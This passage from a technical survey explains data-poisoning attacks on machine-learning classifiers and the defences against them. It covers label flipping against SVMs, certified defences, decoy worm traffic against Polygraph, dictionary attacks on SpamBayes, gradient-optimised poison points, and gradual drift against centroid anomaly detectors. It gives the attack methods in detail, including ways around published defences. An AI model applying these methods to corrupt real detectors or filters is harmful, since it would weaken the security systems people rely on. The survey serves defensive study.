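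In their 2015 experiments, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues addressed the weak starting point by tuning each SVM before attacking it. On five data sets with 500 training examples each, the four optimised attacks raised the error to nearly 50% by flipping 20% of the labels. Random, nearest-first and furthest-first flips barely reached 30% with the same number of flips. They also found that curved boundaries could make an SVM easier to attack, because a few well-placed false labels can bend them.

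### A correction that assumes random flips

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov proposed a defence in the same paper as their attack. SVM training uses the labels only in products, through a matrix with entries yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ). Suppose each label flips independently with probability μ. The flips multiply the expected product of two different examples' labels by (1 − 2μ)², which is 0.64 when μ is 10%. A label multiplied by itself is always 1. The defence therefore multiplies every off-diagonal entry by this factor and leaves the diagonal unchanged.

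The diagonal is now large compared with the rest of the matrix, so training penalises a large weight αᵢ on any single example more heavily. This spreads the weight over more examples, so no single label matters as much.

On clean data, the right value of μ is zero. Any higher value gives influence to examples that ordinary training would ignore, so the SVM fits the correctly labelled examples near the boundary less closely. Whoever trains the SVM also has to choose μ without knowing how many labels are wrong.

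The larger problem is that the correction assumes random classification noise, and an attacker's flips are not random. When Xiao, Xiao and Eckert adapted ALFA to attack the corrected SVM, the SVM withstood random flips but still suffered badly from chosen ones. They concluded that methods built on random label noise may rest on too optimistic an assumption when there is an attacker.

### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

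Furthest-first flips do a lot of damage to linear classifiers, but they are easy to spot. An email full of links but labelled "legitimate" will mostly have spam near it. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) builds a defence on this. For each training example, the defence finds the k nearest other examples. If the most common label among them has a share of at least η, a threshold between one half and 1, the example gets that label.

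They tested it against their own attack, which picks flips one at a time. In each round, the attack tries flipping each remaining label, retrains the classifier each time, and keeps the flip that most increases the loss on separate validation data. Choosing 20 flips among 100 examples this way takes 1,810 trainings, whereas an exhaustive search would take about 5 × 10²⁰.

Paudice and colleagues attacked a linear classifier with the hinge loss, trained on 100 examples from each of three data sets. With 20% of the labels flipped, its error rose by a factor of 2.8 on breast-cancer records, 6.0 on handwritten 1s and 7s, and 4.5 on spam. They did not report the effect of random flips for comparison. With relabelling, the error returned to about its level before the attack on the cancer and spam data and stayed very slightly higher on the digits. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier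 slightly worse, since it also changes some correct labels where the classes overlap.

These are good results for such a simple method, but the test favoured it. The defender chose k using validation data that the attacker could not alter, and the attacker did not account for the relabelling.

An attacker who knows about the defence can flip examples that lie close together. If k is 10 and the attacker flips a single spam message whose ten nearest neighbours all have the correct label, the defence restores its correct label. But if the attacker flips a tight group of 11 messages that are one another's nearest neighbours, each has ten neighbours with the same false label, so the group keeps its false labels at any value of η. The defence would even give a false label to a correctly labelled message in the middle of the group. The attack in the threshold example, which flips every label in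 one interval, works against this defence for the same reason.

With a larger k, an attacker has to flip more points to form such a group. Paudice and colleagues found that larger values did better under heavy poisoning, but slightly worse under light or no poisoning. They left defending against flipped points that work together as an open problem, and expected it to need more advanced methods.

### Certificates from added noise

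A defence that stops known attacks may fail against new ones. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no set of up to r label flips could have changed a particular prediction. It does not prove that the prediction is correct.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) obtains certificates by deliberately adding random label noise. In principle, the method makes many copies of the training set, flips every label in each copy with probability q, trains a model on each copy, and lets the models vote. If q is 40%, a label that the attacker has flipped differs from its original value in 60% of the copies instead of 40%. A few such changes barely alter the mix of training sets, so they can't overturn a large majority.

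For two classes, if a share p of the votes goes to the winner, the result is safe against any r flips with

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))).

If the winner gets 99% of the votes, the formula certifies the prediction against 19 flips when q = 40%, but against none when q = 10%, because the smaller amount of added noise masks too little of the effect of the attacker's flips. More noise also makes the models worse and the majority smaller, so the defender has to find a balance. A tighter calculation certifies about twice as many flips but takes longer.

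Training these models and counting their votes would not work, because with q = 10%, certifying 100 flips by the formula requires the losing class to get only about one vote in 10¹⁵³, and no sample could establish that. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore used a classifier that fits the labels by least squares. Its score for a test example is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the features. This let them calculate a bound on the probability that random flips would change the outcome, without drawing any random labels. The features must come from a source that the attacker's labels cannot affect, such as a network trained on other data or without labels.

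On a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, Rosenfeld and colleagues could change over 99% of an undefended model's test predictions with at most 23 label flips per prediction. The defended model classified 81.3% of the test images correctly, with a certificate that up to 23 flips would not change the prediction. This is a demanding standard because the attacker may choose different flips for each test image. When the researchers attacked their own defence, the number of flips needed was reasonably close to the certified number, so the certificates do not greatly understate the defence's robustness.

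The method did less well with more classes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, it correctly classified half the test images with a certificate against 175 flips, or 0.35% of the labels. It also lowers accuracy somewhat. For handwritten 1s and 7s, accuracy on clean data was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended model.

### Certificates from a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) derives certificates from a simpler kind of vote. It splits the training labels into separate partitions, trains one model on each, and predicts the class with the most votes. Each label belongs to only one partition, so flipping it can affect only one model.

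Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 for "spam". One flip changes at most one vote, which takes one from the 70 and adds one to the 30, so the lead shrinks by two. After 19 flips the vote is 51 to 49 at worst, and "spam" still wins. After 20 it may be 50 to 50. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class with the lower number in the list of classes, so the prediction is safe against 20 flips if "spam" comes first in the list and against 19 if it comes second. In general, with n₁ votes for the winner and n₂ for the runner-up, the certificate is

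r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With more than two classes, the defender takes the rival that gives the lowest r.

Levine and Feizi's version of the method for label flips assigns examples to partitions by their features alone, because a flip that moved an example to another partition could affect two models. An attacker who flips labels leaves the features unchanged, so every model can learn from the features of all the examples and use labels only from its own partition. This makes it possible to train useful models on very few labels.

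The results for this version show what a defender gives up for a stronger certificate. MNIST is a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The last column gives the number of label flips at which half the test images are still classified correctly and certified.

| Data | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Flips certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 |
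| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

No certificate can exceed half the number of models, so a large certificate requires many models, each with few labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, each has 50 labels. The individual models are weak, but voting makes up for much of this, and the certificates are more than twice as large as those of Rosenfeld and colleagues on the same data. Still, 392 flips are only 0.8% of CIFAR-10's labels, and 645 are 1.1% of MNIST's.

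Much of the guarantee's strength comes from assuming that the features are trustworthy. Levine and Feizi also give a version for attackers who can add or remove examples as well, in which each model learns only from its own partition. On CIFAR-10 with 50 models, its accuracy was 70.2%, and the median certificate covered nine insertions or deletions. A label flip counts as one deletion and one insertion, so this certificate covers four flips, compared with 25 when the features are trustworthy.

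Certificates can, however, be very large when the data is easy and the features are safe. For handwritten 1s and 7s, a specialised version certified every correctly classified test image, 95.5% of the total, against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels (46%). A likely explanation is that the two digits look so different that a model can separate them without labels, and needs the labels only to identify which group is which digit.

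The vote count can also understate how safe a prediction is. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) notes that it relies on a worst-case assumption that a single flip can always change a model's vote. If every model in the 70-to-30 example changed its vote only after three flips, an attacker would need 60 flips to force a tie. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes another way to divide the data, called bagging, which trains the models on random subsets that may overlap and gives guarantees that hold with high probability.

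### Training against a simulated attacker

Certificates cover flips of roughly 1% of the labels on the ten-class tasks, while the attacks on SVMs were allowed to flip 10% or 20%. Against attacks that large, defenders mostly have to rely on methods that work in tests but don't guarantee individual predictions. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) proposes one such method, FLORAL, which repeatedly attacks the model during training.

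FLORAL starts from an ordinary SVM. In each round, a simulated attacker ranks the training examples by their weights αᵢ and flips the labels of k examples chosen at random from the top B. FLORAL then trains the SVM for one small step on these labels. The next round starts from the original labels and the updated weights. Over many rounds, the model reaches a boundary that does not depend too much on any small set of influential labels.

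Bal and colleagues decided against training against the flips with the highest hinge loss, because such flips lie far from the boundary, where they are easy to detect. They argue that flips of the support vectors are more dangerous, and the weights αᵢ identify the support vectors directly. This need not contradict the finding that nearest-first flips do little harm, because support vectors are not simply the examples nearest the boundary. An SVM also gives high weights to examples well inside the wrong class.

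That may also explain why FLORAL can help when the training data is already poisoned. A mislabelled example on the wrong side of the boundary gets the maximum weight C, so the simulated attacker is likely to pick it and flip its label back to the correct one. Bal and colleagues call this implicit sanitisation.

In experiments by Bal and colleagues, FLORAL stayed more accurate than the other defences as the attacker's budget grew. It also improved on RoBERTa, a language model, in classifying film reviews with poisoned labels, and it held up against ALFA, the revised 2011 attack and the greedy attack of Paudice and colleagues. They also prove that training that starts close enough to an equilibrium between model and attacker stays near it and converges to it. The proof shows that the procedure is stable, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the damage from an attacker who chooses flips another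 way.

### How close flips come to controlling the gradient

All the attacks described so far fix the false labels before training begins. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an attacker who can choose the false labels again in every round of training. Several workers compute gradients (the directions in which to adjust the model's parameters) on their own examples, and a server combines them. An attacker who fully controls some workers can send any gradient. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi asked how much of the damage done by such an attacker could be done by changing only labels.

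El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi study an attacker who sees the model and the honest gradient, and picks flips that make the combined gradient point as far away from the honest one as possible. These flips are easy to find for softmax regression, a standard linear classifier for several classes, because each example contributes its own term to the average gradient and changing one label does not affect the other terms. The attacker can therefore score every possible flip separately and take the best ones within the budget. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this is the best choice for a single round. The method avoids the combinatorial search of the SVM attacks only because it optimises one round at a time. Finding the flips that do the most damage by the end of training is still hard.

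On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random flips, and the damage was measurable even when few labels were flipped. For the same number of flips, the damage was often greater when the attacker had more labels to choose from. For example, an attacker can flip 5% of all labels by controlling half the data and flipping a tenth of it, or by controlling only 5% and flipping all of it. In the second case, the attacker can choose the false labels but not which examples to corrupt, and so loses most of the advantage over random flips.

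El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi compared label flips with a gradient attack called Little-is-Enough, in which malicious workers send gradients shifted a moderate distance from the honest average. They trained a small neural network and combined gradients using either the median or the trimmed mean, which both limit the effect of extreme values. Chosen flips did almost as much damage as Little-is-Enough, and random flips consistently did less. Their explanation is that a gradient computed from real examples with valid labels looks much like an honest one, so the server is unlikely to discard it.

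The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Little-is-Enough is a restrained attack, designed to look honest. If the server takes a plain average, a worker can send a gradient large enough to ruin the model in one step, which label flips cannot do. The trimmed mean removed only the top and bottom 10% of values, while the attackers' share ran from 5% to 45%, so the defence was too weak at most of the shares tested. The attacker also knew everything about the model. Even so, checking for unusual gradients is unlikely to be enough against someone who can choose labels, because false labels can damage the model through gradients that look normal.

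## Corrupted samples rather than corrupted labels

Someone who sends email or network traffic usually has no access to the labels in a training set, but they do control the content from which the training algorithm computes its features. This can be enough for an effective attack. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a spam filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail by controlling 1% of its training messages, all of them correctly labelled spam.

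### How Polygraph coped with noise

A computer worm spreads by sending copies of itself to vulnerable machines. A firewall can block it using a signature, a pattern of bytes that appears in the worm's traffic and almost nowhere else. Polymorphic worms try to avoid this by changing most of their bytes from one copy to the next, but every copy still has to trigger the same flaw in the victim's software. In *Polygraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2005) surveyed more than fifteen such flaws, found that triggering nearly all of them required certain fixed bytes, and built a system to extract those bytes automatically.

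Polygraph compares two pools of network flows (a flow is the content of one connection). A separate flow classifier puts traffic that looks like an attack in a suspicious pool and other traffic in an innocuous pool. Polygraph then finds tokens, byte strings that recur in the suspicious pool, and builds three types of signature from them. A conjunction signature matches any flow that contains all its tokens, and a token-subsequence signature also requires them in a fixed order. A Bayes signature gives each token a score and matches any flow whose total exceeds a threshold.

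Flow classifiers make mistakes, so the suspicious pool contains some innocent flows. A single one can ruin a conjunction signature, because the worm's fixed bytes are no longer common to every flow. Polygraph therefore clusters the flows and generates a signature for each cluster. It starts with one cluster per flow and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose shared tokens match the fewest innocent flows. It stops when every remaining merge would produce a signature that matches too much innocent traffic. Copies of a worm merge early because they share tokens that are rare elsewhere, while unrelated web requests normally stay apart because they share little beyond the protocol's standard text.

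Newsome and colleagues tested this by mixing five worm flows with up to 50 innocent flows, drawn at random from real traffic. Clustering still isolated the worm when 91% of the pool was noise, although it also turned some groups of innocent flows into signatures. Bayes signatures worked until noise passed 80%, and then missed every worm. Polygraph was set to ignore any token found in less than 20% of the suspicious flows, and beyond 80% noise the worm's tokens fell below this cut-off.

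### Noise designed to mislead

*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) studies a worm that makes its own noise by sending a harmless decoy along with each copy of itself. The decoy has the same source and destination as the worm, so the common types of flow classifier would put both in the suspicious pool. The decoys lack the bytes that trigger the flaw the worm exploits. Unlike randomly chosen innocent flows, which have no particular resemblance to the worm, they contain content that exploits a statistical weakness in each of Polygraph's methods.

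Clustering treats two flows as similar if the bytes they share are rare in innocent traffic. If each shared byte matches an innocent flow with probability p, independently of the others, then n shared bytes all match with probability pⁿ. A longer overlap therefore looks more distinctive, even if its bytes are random. Each decoy overlaps more with its own copy of the worm than the copies do with one another. In the experiments, the worm's most distinctive fixed string was two bytes long and appeared in 7 of 100,459 innocent flows. A longer random string would probably appear in none of them.

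Polygraph therefore tends to merge each copy of the worm with its decoy rather than another copy. Adding a third flow to such a pair usually leaves only protocol text in common, so merging stops there. The signatures of these pairs contain random bytes that the next copy of the worm will not contain. Newsome and colleagues had warned that a coincidental similarity could cause a bad early merge, which the algorithm never undoes, and the decoys create such similarities deliberately. Comparing all possible groupings might reveal the mistake but would take far too long.

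The Bayes signatures fail for a different reason. The score of a token t is

λ(t) = log( P(t | suspicious) / P(t | innocuous) ),

and Polygraph adds up the scores of all the tokens in a flow. Adding them makes sense only if tokens occur independently of one another. The decoys violate this assumption with overlapping fragments of a string that appears in a minority of innocent requests, such as the name of a browser version. A fragment found in half the suspicious flows and 12% of the innocent ones scores log(0.5/0.12), or about 1.4, which is weak evidence of a worm. But an innocent request containing the whole string contains every fragment, so Polygraph counts the same weak evidence many times. Eight fragments would add up to 11.4, while the worm itself scored about 9.5 in one of the tests. Any threshold low enough to catch the worm would then also block everyone using that browser.

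Polygraph's code was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version and tested it on a simulated worm and real web requests from an academic network. With ten copies of the worm and ten decoys, the Bayes signature could not catch the worm without also blocking 11.7% of the harmless flows.

They then attacked all three types of signature at once, using five copies of the worm and either one or two decoys per copy. They counted a conjunction or token-subsequence attack as successful if no signature of that type matched the worm. An attack on the Bayes signature succeeded if the signature caught the worm but matched more than 1% of innocuous flows. The table gives the share of successful attacks for two choices of planted strings, A (45 runs) and B (20 runs).

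| Signature | 50% noise, A | 50% noise, B | 67% noise, A | 67% noise, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% | 65% | 88.9% | 95% |
| Token-subsequence | 60.0% | 40% | 73.3% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| All three at once | 44.4% | 20% | 62.2% | 85% |

At 50% noise, designed decoys nearly always spoiled the Bayes signature, which had withstood 80% random noise. They also often defeated clustering, which had withstood 91% random noise. All three signatures failed together in fewer than half the runs, so a defender who generated all three, as Polygraph recommended, would usually still have had a useful one. To defeat all three in most runs, the attacker needed two decoys per copy of the worm. Chance also affects the result, because two copies sometimes share extra random bytes, and the algorithm can then score merging them as highly as merging a copy with its decoy.

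Perdisci and colleagues considered two repairs. One is to discard flows that contain the planted strings, but a sample of 5,000 web requests yielded about 300 candidate strings, and a worm could switch between them. The other is to count each byte of a flow towards only one token. This would stop the repeated counting, but an attacker could still plant several separate strings, probably with less effect. They concluded that the real weakness was the flow classifier, which let the decoys into the pool.

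### Misleading samples with correct labels

The decoys are harmless flows in a pool of supposed attacks, so they are in effect mislabelled. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, pointed out that a reliable classifier would keep them out of the pool, for instance by running the vulnerable software and checking whether a flow takes control of it. But they showed that accurate labels do not solve the problem, because the worm itself can carry misleading content.

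A conjunction signature requires every token that the known copies have in common. If the early copies all contain 400 tokens that the worm doesn't need, the signature will require all 400 and miss any copy that leaves one out. Polygraph can correct the signature once it has seen such a copy, but the worm's author can then drop another token. Newsome and colleagues modelled this for a million vulnerable machines, assuming that every corrected signature reached all of them instantly. In the model, the worm infected 33% of the machines before a lasting signature existed, compared with about 0.5% for an ordinary polymorphic worm. Bayes signatures still work when a worm drops tokens this way, but a worm can defeat them by carrying correlated tokens of the kind that Perdisci and colleagues put in the decoys.

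Spam filters have the same weakness. Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a widely used filter that learns how strongly each word suggests spam. Its basic score for a word w is

P(w) = s / (s + h),

where s is the fraction of the spam in the training set that contains w, and h is the fraction of the legitimate mail that does. SpamBayes moves the scores of rarely seen words towards a default value. It then combines up to 150 of a message's most telling words to classify the message as legitimate, spam or unsure.

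Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word appears in 50 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages. Its score is 0.09, which indicates legitimate mail. If 101 new spam messages all contain the word, the score rises to 0.68, which indicates spam. A more common word, found in 2,000 legitimate messages and 500 spam messages, would only go from 0.20 to 0.23. The attack therefore works mainly through less common words. An attacker who doesn't know which of these the victim's correspondents use can include them all.

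Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an earlier test of the idea, from 2004, in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd made a filter less precise by adding common English words to spam. Nelson and colleagues later put tens of thousands of words in each message. A list of 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups did more damage than a dictionary of 98,568 words, because it included slang and common misspellings. With the Usenet list, adding 101 attack messages to 10,000 ordinary ones made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. A user whose filter performs this badly is likely to turn it off, which lets all the spam through.

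The 1% figure is a share of messages, and it understates the size of the attack because attack messages are very long. When they made up 2% of the training set, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original messages. At 1%, they would still account for about three quarters of the text. A defender who checked message lengths would therefore notice the attack. Nelson and colleagues thought attackers could adapt to such checks but did not test this.

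An attacker who only wants to block one message, such as a rival's bid, can send much shorter spam containing words likely to appear in that message. Nelson and colleagues targeted 20 legitimate messages, adding 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. Guessing 30% of the words in the target message was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

### Testing each message before training on it

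Checking labels would not catch any of these messages, because they really are spam. Nelson and colleagues proposed judging a message by its effect on the filter instead. Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), works as follows:

1. Draw 20 messages for training and 50 for validation from mail that the filter already has.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
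3. Compare how many of the 50 validation messages each filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this with five random draws, and reject the new message if it does too much harm on average.

The training set is tiny because the effect of one message among 10,000 would usually be too small to measure.

In a preliminary test, RONI caught every message from the dictionary-style attacks and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so a threshold between these figures separated the two groups. The gap is fairly small, though, and a larger sample of ordinary spam might include messages that exceed the threshold.

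RONI could not distinguish attacks on a single message from ordinary spam. The targeted message has not arrived yet, and the 50 validation messages may have little in common with it. A later version, target-aware RONI, also checks the effect on the attacker's targets. But as *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) notes, the defender then has to know what the targets are.

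Even knowing the attacker's target may not be enough. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) tested both versions of RONI on poisoned samples aimed at Drebin, an Android malware detector. The target-aware version caught more of them, but both missed most of the samples that did little harm individually. A stricter threshold catches more, but the attacker can respond with samples that each do less harm. RONI also needs clean mail to start from, since an attacker who has already poisoned the pool can distort the comparison.

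Nelson and colleagues tried a second defence, which resets the cut-offs between legitimate, unsure and spam after each round of training. It relies on a dictionary attack raising the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. The filter no longer classified any legitimate mail as spam, but with 1% attack messages it marked almost all actual spam as unsure.

### Poison points found by gradient

The spam attacks rely on knowing roughly how the filter scores words. For an SVM, an attacker can calculate what the poisoned sample should look like. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, fixed the label of one added training point in advance and searched for the features x_c that maximise

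L(x_c) = Σ max(0, 1 − y_k f(x_k)).

The sum runs over correctly labelled validation examples, and f is the SVM trained on the original data plus the poison point. This is the same two-level problem as with label flips, except that features can vary continuously, so the attacker can use gradient ascent to increase L.

The difficulty is that x_c affects L partly through the victim's training, and no simple formula gives the trained SVM. Biggio and colleagues obtained the gradient from conditions that every trained SVM satisfies. Each support vector i on the edge of the margin has yᵢf(xᵢ) = 1 exactly, and the weights satisfy Σ αⱼyⱼ = 0. If the poison point moves slightly, the weights and the offset b have to change so that these equations still hold. Write Qᵢⱼ for yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ), where K is the kernel, and S for the set of support vectors on the margin. Differentiating the conditions then gives

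- Σ_{j∈S} Qᵢⱼ dαⱼ + yᵢ db = −α_c dQᵢ_c, for each i in S;
- Σ_{j∈S} yⱼ dαⱼ = 0.

These are linear equations, and solving them shows how the trained SVM responds to a small movement of the poison point. The chain rule then gives the change in the validation loss. The attack starts with a copy of a real example under the wrong label, moves it a small step along the gradient, updates the SVM and repeats until the loss stops rising. The steps have to be small because the equations hold only while the same examples remain support vectors. The search may also end at a local maximum of the loss rather than the global one. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) also replaces the victim's training with its optimality conditions, but for logistic regression instead of an SVM.

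Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on linear SVMs trained on 100 images to distinguish two handwritten digits. In the runs they show, adding a single image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The starting image, an ordinary digit with the wrong label, did significantly less damage, so much of the increase came from changing the pixels. These are individual examples from very small training sets. Averaged over many runs, the error grew steadily with the number of poison points, but it varied widely between runs.

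As the attack made the images more harmful, it also made their false labels more plausible. The lower stroke of a 7 labelled "1" straightened to resemble a 1, and the lower part of a 9 labelled "8" became rounder. A defence that relabels examples to match their neighbours may therefore be less likely to correct such an image than an unaltered one with the wrong label.

Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that their attacker must control the label of the added point. If people assign the labels, the poisoned sample has to make them choose the label the attacker wants. The attacker must also turn the chosen features into a real object, which is easy for pixels but harder for email.

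An attacker can poison training data even when the labels come from a trusted source. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack on malware detectors that learn from the verdicts of antivirus software. The attacker exploits differences between what the antivirus software and the detector treat as malicious, so they don't need to alter any labels. With one source of labels, the attack succeeded on an average of 92% of its targets without any defence. Several existing defences, including filters that removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, usually left the success rate close to 92%.

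Cleaning labels therefore cannot stop this class of attack. The certificates against label flips do not cover it either, since they assume that the attacker does not change the features. A defender has to examine the samples themselves, by checking their distance from other data, their origin or their effect on the model.

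## Slow drift in models that keep learning

Checking how far a sample lies from normal data only works while the model's definition of normal stays fixed. Many detectors retrain on recent data because what they monitor changes. An attacker can use this retraining to shift what counts as normal, with samples that each look ordinary when they arrive. Researchers have done this to network-traffic detectors based on principal components, and Nguyen and colleagues to smart-home gateways, by feeding them small amounts of malware traffic.

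The extent of such an attack depends mostly on the attacker's share of the new data. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved this for a very simple detector. An attacker who supplies all the new data can move the detector as far as they like, but one who supplies a fifth of the data can move it by at most a quarter of its radius on average, however long they continue.

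### What counts as drift

Let p_t(x, y) be the distribution from which a stream draws its example at time t, with features x and label y. Concept drift means that this distribution changes over time. It is the product of two factors,

p_t(x, y) = p_t(x) · p_t(y | x),

and either can change. Take the spam filter that counts links, and suppose its user subscribes to newsletters with six links each. Messages with six links used to be spam and are now mostly wanted, so p(y | x) has changed and the old threshold of 4 gives wrong answers. If the user instead starts getting more messages with no links, only p(x) has changed and the threshold still works. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, call the first case real drift and the second virtual drift. Virtual drift can still cause trouble by triggering needless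 retraining. An anomaly detector without labels can observe only changes in p(x).

Drift also varies in speed. In sudden drift, the stream draws from a distribution D₀ up to some moment and from D₁ afterwards. In gradual drift, the changeover lasts from time t₁ to time t₂, and an example in between comes from D₁ with probability

α = (t − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁).

Halfway through the drift, half the examples are of the new kind. Drift can also pass through intermediate states, as when a sensor's readings rise slightly each week.

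### How a drift detector decides to retrain

Some systems retrain on a schedule. Others use a drift detector, a separate program that monitors the stream and signals when the model is out of date. One of the first and most popular is the Drift Detection Method (DDM) of 2004, which tracks the classifier's error rate. If the error rate over i examples is p, the standard deviation of this estimate is

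s = √(p(1 − p)/i).

DDM stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals drift at p_min + 3s_min. After the warning, it collects incoming examples and trains a new classifier on them in the background. At the drift signal, the new classifier replaces the old one.

Suppose a classifier has made 90 errors on 900 examples, its best record so far. Then p_min is 10% and s_min is 1%, so the warning comes at 12% and the drift signal at 13%. If the classifier then gets 30% of new examples wrong, the warning comes after about 50 of them and the drift signal after about 100. The replacement therefore starts with only about 50 training examples. An attacker who causes the errors that trigger the drift signal may also supply many of these examples.

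DDM needs correct labels to count errors, and labels are expensive. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, note that detectors without labels monitor the features, and so raise false alarms about changes that do not affect accuracy. Their earlier method reduces these alarms by tracking how many examples fall close to the decision boundary, where a change is more likely to affect accuracy.

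Sethi and Kantardzic use the term "adversarial drift" for attacks in which someone probes a trained classifier to find out what it accepts, then sends malicious samples that get past it. These attacks change the malicious class in the stream, so a defender who can label the new samples should retrain on them. This differs from poisoning, where the attacker drifts the data so that retraining on it damages the model.

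### The same traffic from an update and an attacker

Suppose two homes have the same security camera. In both, the camera starts sending a few encrypted packets to an unfamiliar server, and over a month these grow to a third of its traffic. In the first home, a firmware update from the manufacturer is gradually moving video storage to a new cloud provider. In the second, an attacker controls the camera and is training the detector to accept a connection they will later use to steal video. The packets in both homes are identical in size, timing and order.

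The distribution p_t(x) changes in the same way in both homes, so by the formal definition both streams have drifted by the same amount. The detector should learn the new traffic in the first home but reject it in the second. As with the flipped labels in the threshold example, it cannot distinguish the two cases from the data alone. It must therefore either accept both the update and the attack or flag both, which raises false alarms about the update.

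Labels would help if an expert could tell that the second camera's packets were malicious, but the attacker may send nothing harmful during that month. "Benign" would then be the correct label for every packet so far, and even the joint distribution p_t(x, y) would be the same in both homes. The drift is adversarial because of who caused it and what they plan to do next, and the definition of concept drift covers neither. The defender needs evidence from outside the stream, such as a signed record of the update from the manufacturer.

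Few attackers can imitate an update this exactly. The centroid detector shows what they can do with less.

### Dragging the centre

Kloft and Laskov published a first version of their analysis in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010). They studied centroid anomaly detection, which several intrusion detection systems have used because it is fast. The detector computes the mean c of its n training points and accepts a new point x if it lies within a radius r of the mean:

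‖x − c‖ ≤ r.

The detector then updates the mean with each accepted point and discards the rejected ones. The radius stays fixed, because a learned radius would give attackers something else to manipulate.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a point A that lies outside this ball. They know the training data and the current centre, and can add points but not change existing ones. A point outside the ball would have no effect, because the detector would discard it. The best choice is therefore an accepted point as far towards A as possible, at the edge of the ball:

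x = c + r·a,

where a is the direction from the original centre to A, as a vector of length 1. The centre moves slightly towards A, the ball moves with it, and the next point can go slightly further. Kloft and Laskov measure progress by the displacement D, the distance the centre has moved towards A divided by r.

Suppose first that the detector remembers every point it has ever accepted. When the k-th attack point arrives, it becomes one of n + k points, so it moves the centre by 1/(n + k) of a radius. After i attack points,

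D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The logarithm comes from comparing the sum with the area under the curve 1/x. Nelson and Joseph had already obtained this result in 2006. Solving for the number of attack points shows that a displacement of D requires at least n(e^D − 1) of them, which grows exponentially with D.

Now suppose the detector keeps a fixed number of points, n. The simplest version removes one copy of the current mean whenever a new point arrives, so the centre moves by (x − c)/n. For a point at the edge this is always 1/n of a radius, and after i attack points

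D = i/n.

The table gives the number of attack points needed when n is 100.

| Displacement in radii | All points remembered (at least) | Fixed window of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 50 |
| 1 | 172 | 100 |
| 2 | 639 | 200 |
| 5 | 14,742 | 500 |

Unlimited memory makes a large shift very expensive but hardly affects a small one.

Other ways of discarding points do not solve the problem. Removing a random point gives the same result on average. Removing the oldest point is worse for the defender, because it removes the attacker's early points first, and those lie nearest the original centre. With n = 100, by the same calculation, the attacker then needs about 118 points instead of 200 to shift the centre by two radii.

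Kloft and Laskov had more hope for a rule that removes the stored point nearest to the new one, since this keeps the stored data varied. They simulated an attack that took the best single step at each stage against a window of 100 points. The displacement still grew in proportion to the number of attack points, and faster when the data had more features. With few features the rule did about as well as unlimited memory, but with many it did worse than removing the mean.

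### An attacker with part of the stream

These attackers supply all the new data. A detector in use would normally also receive honest data, which pulls the centre back. Suppose each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν and is otherwise an honest point from a distribution whose mean is the original centre. When the centre has moved by D, an attack point pushes it forward by 1/n, and an honest point pulls it back by D/n on average. The expected change per point is therefore

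(ν − (1 − ν)D)/n.

At first D is zero and the attack makes progress, but as D grows, so does the pull of the honest points. Progress stops when the two cancel out, at

D = ν/(1 − ν).

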